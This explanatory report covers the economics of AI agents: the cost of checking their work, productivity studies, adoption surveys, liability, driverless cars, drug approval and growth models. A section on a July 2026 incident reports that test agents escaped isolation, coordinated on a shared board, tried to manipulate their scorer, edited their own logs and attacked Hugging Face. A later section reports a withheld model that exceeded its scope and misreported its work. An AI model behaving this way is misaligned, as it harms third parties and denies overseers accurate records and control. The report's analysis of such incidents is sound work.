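*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

This is less than *H* when

*p* > (*a* + *c*) ÷ *H*

If an attempt costs $10, checking it costs $60 and having a person do the task costs $200, using the agent saves money once it succeeds more than 35% of the time, so an agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using. If better tests and clearer reports cut the cost of checking to $20, the threshold falls to 15%.

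This calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses a share *m* of failures, and each missed failure costs the firm *L*, the average cost becomes

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*H* + *mL*]

The table shows the success rate the agent then needs, with the other numbers unchanged.

| | Missed failure costs $2,000 | Missed failure costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Checker misses 10% of failures | 66% | 94% |
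| Checker misses 50% of failures | 88% | 99% |

A fair comparison also has to count people's mistakes. If a person working unchecked makes the same $2,000 mistake 5% of the time, the person costs $300 a job once mistakes are included. With a checker who misses 10% of the agent's failures, the agent then needs a success rate of only 51%, down from 66%. Firms that expect perfection from an agent but ignore their staff's errors will reject some agents that would save them money.

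Checking also limits how much a very good agent can save. If the company checks every job, even a perfect agent costs $70, and $60 of that is checking. In the example with $2,000 mistakes and a checker who misses 10% of failures, checking every job saves more than it costs until the agent succeeds about 96% of the time. Above that, the company would do better to check only a sample. But it would need to check several hundred jobs to be confident that the agent was that good, and it might have to start again whenever the model or the work changed.

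A study by the software company Workday found that people spend 37% to 40% of the time AI appears to save them on reviewing and correcting its output (cited in Hazan, 2026, *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*).

### What factories did with electricity

Economists often use the history of electric power in factories to explain slow returns from a new technology. The economic historian Paul David described this history in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to Hazan's summary, the electric dynamo arrived in the 1880s but did not measurably raise productivity across the economy until the 1920s.

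A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts running through the building. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Factories had several storeys so that many machines could be close to the engine. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but everyone worked much as before.

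The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order the work required, in cheaper single-storey buildings. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to abandon a working factory to get these benefits. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and did not supply more than half until around 1920.

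Giving staff an AI assistant while changing nothing else is a bit like replacing the steam engine and keeping the shafts. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant quoted by Peck, says AI has made writing code faster but hasn't sped up deciding what to do with it. A firm that does redesign its work may look less productive at first, because it pays for training and new procedures immediately, while the benefits arrive later and the accounts don't record the new procedures as an asset. Economists call the resulting dip and recovery a productivity J-curve.

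The comparison with electricity is a weak guide to how long AI will take. Electricity was delayed partly by the need for redesign, but also because power stations and lines took decades to spread and power was expensive at first. A firm with an internet connection can start using the latest AI model on the day it comes out. It can also change many office procedures without waiting for a building to wear out. AI can help with the redesign itself, for example by helping to rewrite old software, which electric motors could not do for factories.

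On the other hand, a factory owner didn't have to check whether a motor had turned the shaft correctly. Firms have to build checking into nearly everything an AI agent does, and the history of electrification doesn't show how long that will take. The history of office computers also suggests a shorter delay. Hazan dates their spread from the late 1970s and the resulting surge in American productivity from 1995, a gap of under 20 years. David's history is therefore a good reason to expect a delay between installing AI and benefiting fully from it, though it is weak evidence that the delay will last 40 years.

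### What AI has done to programmers' output

Software is the best place to look for early benefits, because programmers adopted AI quickly and leave detailed records of their work. The best-known early result comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to the time they spent reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code.

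The tools in that trial date from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones took 4% less, but both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the developers who most valued AI often declined to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made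 people less willing to work without AI.

METR has since tried comparing one AI model with another, so that nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model alone therefore made the work 1.8 times faster, but the pilot covered only one task, and it had a clear numerical goal, the kind of task on which AI tends to do best.

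#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) each engineer completed within a year. The company provided AI tools without spending limits.

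Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other trends. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. The full 2.09-fold increase would be due to AI only if AI also caused the rise that all developers shared, for example through better review software. The company didn't assign AI at random, and busy developers may use it more, so even the lower figure is uncertain.

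Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Output rose by 44% on codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% on older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. Old software may therefore slow AI adoption, much as old factory buildings slowed electrification.

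The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that people didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. But between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Review became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

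In terms of the checking formula, the company reduced *c* and risked increasing *m*. That may have been a good decision. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But undone changes are a crude measure of quality, and some faults take years to appear. Because this company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending, He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

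#### From code to finished products

Counting pull requests still doesn't measure whether anyone gets more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

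| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Gains are smaller on measures further from typing code. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that neither can easily replace the other.

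To see how much this matters, suppose that one stage of production combines code *A* with human effort *E*, and that both start at 1 and have equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage's output is

(½*A*^−3 + ½*E*^−3)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the formula shows why even a huge increase in code can lead to a small increase in releases.

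Releases are also an imperfect measure, since each one may now contain more improvements. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces to see whether people used the extra software. New apps had become more common in three of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share didn't attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. These results don't cover software that firms write for themselves, where an improvement could be valuable without appearing in an app store.

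The two studies are reasonably consistent. The company that doubled its pull requests set its target at a middle stage of the process, where the GitHub data also show large gains. A manager who wants to know whether AI is benefiting the business should measure something closer to what customers receive.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The most useful official series for the United States comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 17.3% of businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the survey ending on 4 October 2026. The rate was much higher among large firms, at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

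This series can't be joined to earlier figures. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about any business function, including marketing and accounting. Plotting the old and new answers as one line will show a surge caused partly by the change in wording.

Other measures give much higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half in September 2026, using data from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers aren't a random sample of businesses. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 78% of American firms used AI. The average across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia was 69%. The survey question listed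 specific technologies, including text generation, image creation and robotics, which may have reminded executives of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. By contrast, Hazan cites a figure of 20% for the European Union from its statistics office, Eurostat.

Employees can also use AI without their firm counting itself as a user. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Part of the gap exists because large firms, which use AI more, employ many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

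These figures all measure how widely firms use AI, and the evidence on how deeply they use it is much less impressive. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and 2% reported that it had led them to reduce employment. About 117,000 businesses answered these questions, around 10% of those asked, so the results could be biased if keen users were more likely to reply.

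Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees for about 1.8. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those 1.8 hours, their total output over a 40-hour week would rise by only 4.5%. But hours of use are becoming a worse measure, because someone can spend five minutes instructing an agent that then works all night. Spending on AI, or the share of finished work that agents produce, would be more informative.

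Most of the executives (89%) reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, which is unsurprising given such light use. The average reported gain was 0.29%. These reports are weak evidence about AI's true effect, since executives can't observe what their sales would have been without it, and even METR's developers couldn't judge its effect on their own work. Also, for most of those three years, agents weren't good enough to do much. For the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of about 2.3%, which is still less than 1% a year. The executives gave these answers before the release of any model that finished a week's work in METR's tests.

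## Permission, liability and trust

A firm can decide for itself how closely to check an agent that writes advertisements. But it needs other people's consent to run driverless taxis or sell a drug, because strangers would get hurt if it misjudged the risk. Regulators, insurers and customers therefore ask for evidence of safety as well as ability, and the failures that worry them most are often too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

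### Proving that failures are rare

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a system fails seriously less than once per million uses therefore takes about three million uses without a serious failure. One serious failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million uses, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

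The formula applies only if the trials resemble real use and the system doesn't change. For example, three million trips in sunshine would provide little evidence about driving in snow.

The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A developer that counted only deaths would therefore need its cars to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) and found that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance.

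Developers can get evidence sooner by counting events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries, or by running simulations. But they then need reason to believe that a car with fewer small crashes will have fewer fatal ones, or that simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

### Who pays and who signs

An insurer faces the same statistical problem when it sets a price. Suppose an agent approves payments and a serious mistake would cost $1 million. After 10,000 clean jobs, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, an expected loss of $300 a job. After a million clean jobs, the expected loss is at most $3 a job. Insurers don't usually charge for the worst plausible case, but a new agent may be hard to insure even if it is very safe.

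Insurers also rely on claims being largely independent. Unlike thousands of human clerks, thousands of companies that use one model might all make the same mistake on the same day. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

If an agent causes a loss that isn't insured, somebody still has to pay for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that gives an agent authority should expect to answer for what the agent does, unless the supplier has agreed to share the cost.

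The state licenses people to practice medicine and law, so a hospital or law firm usually has a licensed professional sign off on what the software produces. This gives an injured patient or client someone to hold responsible, but it makes the work safer only if the professional can catch the software's mistakes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, so requiring human supervision can settle who takes the blame without preventing much harm.

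### Nineteen years of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of any AI system in moving from demonstration to paid service in a dangerous setting. In November 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race at a disused air force base in California. The cars had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic laws and avoiding other vehicles. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course. Google hired several of the competitors and started a project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

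| Date | Step | Main obstacles to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Six cars finish DARPA's race | Pedestrians and unusual events on ordinary streets |
| October 2015 | Google gives a blind man a ride alone in Austin | Doing the same dependably across a whole district |
| Late 2017 | Waymo tests cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat | More engineering and safety evidence |
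| December 2018 | Waymo starts charging for rides near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers | Safety evidence, then the pandemic |
| October 2020 | Anyone near Phoenix can hail a car with no driver | Harder streets in San Francisco and separate Californian permits |
| August 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours | Building cars, preparing new cities, further permits |

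The last column is a simplification, because several obstacles usually applied at once. Regulation can't explain most of the delay before 2020. Arizona imposed few rules on driverless cars, and Waymo still took three years to get from its first driverless tests there to a service open to everyone. Permits mattered more in California. The state's regulator twice postponed its 2023 vote while San Francisco officials complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire engines, although the postponements added only about six weeks.

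Losing permission can harm a company far more than waiting for it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, Waymo's main rival. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

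By September 2026 Waymo was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet, which total at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that the expansion happened within a single week in October.

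*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state over the third quarter. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so at that pace Waymo would account for only about 0.04% of the state's driving.

Waymo reported 201 collisions in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 per million the previous quarter. The fall is much too large to be due to chance. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so comparing this rate with police records of human crashes would be unfair to Waymo. The quarter's mileage is also too low to show much about deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would have had about 0.4 deaths over the same distance, so a quarter without any would be likely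 even if Waymo's cars were no safer.

The evidence on serious injuries is better. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries or worse. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the difference is large enough that it would probably remain under a less favourable comparison. The result applies to the mostly warm cities where Waymo operated, and is weak evidence about icy country roads.

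Waymo's service still has setbacks. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Every car ran the same software, so the fault could affect the whole fleet. In 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and Hubbard links the pause to a summer dip in rides. Remote staff still help the cars, and did so 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides. Cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, which adds to the cost of the service but not to its benefit.

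### Why medicine waits

Liability is one reason radiology software hasn't replaced radiologists, despite strong test results. Regulators have cleared most of the software only to assist doctors, who remain responsible for the diagnosis. Mousa reports that some American malpractice policies cover only readings that a physician has reviewed and signed. A hospital that let software work alone would take on the legal risk itself.

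A few systems do work alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ordinary clinics, it caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. Its maker accepts liability for the system's errors and carries malpractice insurance. The system is much easier to insure than software that reads any scan for any disease, because it checks for one condition and a false alarm usually leads to a visit to an eye doctor.

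Evidence on harder questions takes longer to gather. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women tested AI in breast cancer screening. Radiologists who used it found more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. The researchers then waited two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings, which the radiologists might have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which shows screening with AI was no worse. The researchers could have tested the software by itself on old scans, but they needed a trial to learn what happens when radiologists rely on it.

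Drugs have to meet an even higher standard. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for treating lung scarring and to design rentosertib, a molecule that acts on it. In a trial in China, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

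The earlier trial was far too small to settle the question. Even if rentosertib caused a dangerous side effect in one patient in 100, there was a 58% chance that none of the 54 people who took it would have had it. Its apparent benefit could also disappear in a larger trial. Two other drugs for the same disease, pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa, slowed the loss of lung capacity in Phase 2 trials and then failed in Phase 3.

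#### Which waits could be shorter

Following patients on rentosertib and on a placebo for months produces knowledge that nobody can currently get another way, but little is learned during the months spent finding hospitals, negotiating contracts and waiting for a regulator to start its review. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people often identify clinical trials as the bottleneck without looking further. They want researchers to ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently.

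Covid-19 vaccines show how much time a determined effort can save. Pfizer and BioNTech got theirs authorised in the United States 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped stages of testing that normally run in sequence, and governments paid for doses before the results were in. But the trials were also quick because infections were common, so differences between the vaccine and placebo groups appeared within months. Scarring of the lungs progresses slowly, so a trial of a treatment for it would take longer to show a difference, however much money was spent.

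Even a large trial can miss rare harms. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its main trial, so a side effect that never appeared there could affect one person in 7,000. Doctors recognised the rare cases of heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only after mass vaccination had begun. A regulator can therefore shorten some waits by approving a product for limited use and monitoring it closely, as long as the regulator can withdraw the product quickly and the harm isn't catastrophic.

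### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents are starting to need permission of this kind, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why. OpenAI was testing its own agents on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. The company had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Without being told to, they also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised parts of its systems.

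METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the behaviour began. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and created a message board in a storage service that the separate test environments shared. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted on it, and they soon worked out how to generate the hidden codes without breaking into anything. They then considered the risk that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

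About 1,200 agents used the board over the following week. They tried to manipulate the scorer and alter the records of their own actions. One had found login credentials for Hugging Face, and later designed a malicious upload that made Hugging Face's server return unrelated files. Hundreds of others were using the method within hours, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked.

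The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because the damage came from agents pursuing a high score by any means available to them. If a difficult task can give an agent a reason to attack someone, an employer can't assume that the agent will never have one.

The incident is poor evidence of how often an office agent would do something similar, because it involved hacking tests, reduced safeguards and mainly an unreleased model that OpenAI had built to be unusually persistent. Anthropic's review of its own tests gives a rate, though for similarly unusual work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Claude models reached the live systems of three organisations in 141,006 cybersecurity runs, about one run in 47,000. The cause was different, as the models had been told they were in a simulation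 but the test environment had internet access.

A company deciding what an agent may do can learn more from how the Hugging Face attack spread than from how often such attacks happen. The agents ran in separate environments, but a shared service let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others. A company with 1,000 agents therefore can't treat them as 1,000 independent risks, and neither can its insurer. The company also has to consider every password and system an agent could find, not just those it assigned. It should keep its records where agents can't change them. OpenAI's agents edited some logs, but the transcripts the investigators used came from elsewhere.

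Such precautions cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If that held for ordinary office agents, the $8.80 hour of software work in the earlier example would cost about $10.60. The increase is small compared with the cost of paying a person to watch, but this monitoring mainly helps detect dangerous behaviour, and someone must still check that the work is right.

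### When developers hold back a model

After the break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. Giving more authority to a model with both faults is particularly unwise, because it may exceed its instructions and then give its supervisor a false account of what it did.

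On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any major training run of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called such cases an aspiration and doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

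Testing before release can miss rare but serious failures. OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-6 Astra before its early September release with a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, among other tests. Even a model with a perfect result on that many tasks could still fail seriously in one task out of 18,000, and a popular model could handle 18,000 tasks within minutes. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and the newsletter Transformer described Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated.

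Tests by different organisations can also support different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Britain's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). For example, it created fake identities and used them to deceive software developers. So although OpenAI's tests were strict enough to stop one model, a model that an outside body found worrying still passed them.

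Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision on GPT-6.1 but that no private company should be the one to make it. A delay costs sales, and rivals can take advantage of it. OpenAI allowed for this pressure in its 2025 safety framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Governments already have some influence. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for weeks after American officials raised cybersecurity concerns, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

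Holding back GPT-6.1 seems to have done the public little harm. People could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date. The company also avoided giving a less honest model to customers who would have connected it to their files and accounts. Repeated delays of a month would add up, but this one seems to have been worthwhile.

Years-long delays are harder to defend in other fields. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and had 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would save about 3,200 lives a year. A needless one-year delay at the start can push back every later stage, so the eventual loss may be a year of benefits at full scale, even if only a few hundred cars are waiting at the time. Kapoor and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to institutions that slow AI down,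 give resistance to driverless cars as an example of defending the status quo in ways that harm society.

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled when driverless cars should be allowed on the road. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, partly because the cars would improve with use. But it would take billions of miles of driving to prove an advantage as small as 10%, and the model can't predict how the public would react to the crashes. Cruise had to take its driverless cars off California's roads after a single crash that it handled badly.

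Regulators and AI companies also have incentives to make the wrong decision about a release. Regulators are too cautious because they will face the victims' families if they approve a deadly product, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that they were waiting. An AI company gets the revenue from an early release while outsiders such as Hugging Face bear part of the risk, which makes companies too hasty. Staged permission reduces both problems if officials decide in advance what evidence they will require for the next stage. California does part of this with driverless taxis by approving new areas separately and publishing collision and mileage data every quarter. AI developers have no equivalent duty to publish how many tasks their agents complete and how often the agents exceed their authority, so an insurer or regulator can't yet calculate the failure rate it needs.

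## From automated tasks to growth in the whole economy

AI can halve the cost of a task and still do little for the economy, because most tasks account for a tiny share of total spending. Economists add up such savings with a simple rule that works well while the savings are small but fails once AI does a large share of all work. Growth forecasts then depend on how much the remaining human work holds back the rest of the economy.

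### Adding up the savings

The rule comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in productivity ≈ the tasks' share of the economy × cost saving on those tasks

Suppose 10% of a country's spending goes on paperwork, and AI makes paperwork a fifth cheaper. That frees 2% of the country's workers and equipment for other work, so the country can produce about 2% more in total. This is a gain in productivity, which here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.

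Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early studies of AI assistants for writing and customer service had found average labour savings of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so the total cost saving on each task was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu also expected firms to invest more, so GDP would rise by closer to 1%.

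The rule is sound for changes of this size, but Acemoglu's inputs are open to challenge. The 14.4% is based on chatbots from 2023 that helped people write, and agents can now do some tasks from start to finish. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which has different costs from language models. If firms used AI for all of the 20% of tasks and halved the cost of those tasks, the rule would give a gain of 10%. Aghion and Bunel reworked the estimate with other data in 2024 and found that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

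The estimate also covers only part of what AI might do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that Acemoglu himself lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity. His 0.66% estimate includes only the savings from automating existing tasks and from helping the people who do them. It leaves out further improvements to tasks that machines already do, as well as new tasks and products, such as a drug that nobody could have discovered without AI. It also leaves out faster research, which would raise productivity year after year.

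Acemoglu thought 0.66% was more likely to be too high than too low, because the early studies looked at tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. He expected smaller savings on work where success depends on context, so he lowered his estimate to 0.53%. Agents' failures at open-ended research support him on this point. But his estimate is best read as the value of 2023's AI for existing work. It is a poor forecast for the decade because the technology has already changed so much.

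### When some tasks hold back the rest

Hulten's rule assumes that the economy stays roughly the same shape. To see what happens after a large change, imagine an economy with only two kinds of work, office work *O* and physical work *P*. Half of the workers do each. The two are poor substitutes, because no amount of accounting will build a house. As with code and human effort, the elasticity of substitution is below 1, so the economy needs both. If it is 0.5, total output is

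1 ÷ (½ ÷ *O* + ½ ÷ *P*)

Output starts at 1, with *O* and *P* both equal to 1. If AI then does unlimited office work for free, the first term in the brackets disappears and output rises to 2. People have all the software and legal advice they could want, but the country has only as many builders and nurses as before. If the office workers retrain and take up physical work, *P* doubles and output reaches 4.

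The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. If people must still do a share *f* of them, output rises to 1/*f* times its old level before anyone moves, and to 1/*f*² times after everyone has moved. The table also gives results for an elasticity of 0.3, at which tasks are even worse substitutes.

| Share of tasks AI does for free | Elasticity 0.5, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
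|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no workers moving to other tasks, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. The gain also depends heavily on whether workers can move. A paralegal can't quickly become an electrician, so output could stay between the figures in the "nobody moves" and "workers move" columns for years.

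The larger numbers depend on AI labour being unlimited as well as free. If AI made it possible to do only ten times as much of the automated work, automating 90% of tasks would multiply output by 5.3 instead of 10, before any workers switched tasks.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". He borrows the idea from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed while almost everything else worked. His main economic example is the computer. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

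Jones had developed the theory earlier with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. In their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but growth can stay steady for a long time. Automated tasks become cheap, so a shrinking share of spending goes to them and a growing share goes to human tasks, which improve slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet still takes as many players as it did in Mozart's day, while their wages have risen with everyone else's. Aghion, Jones and Jones also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

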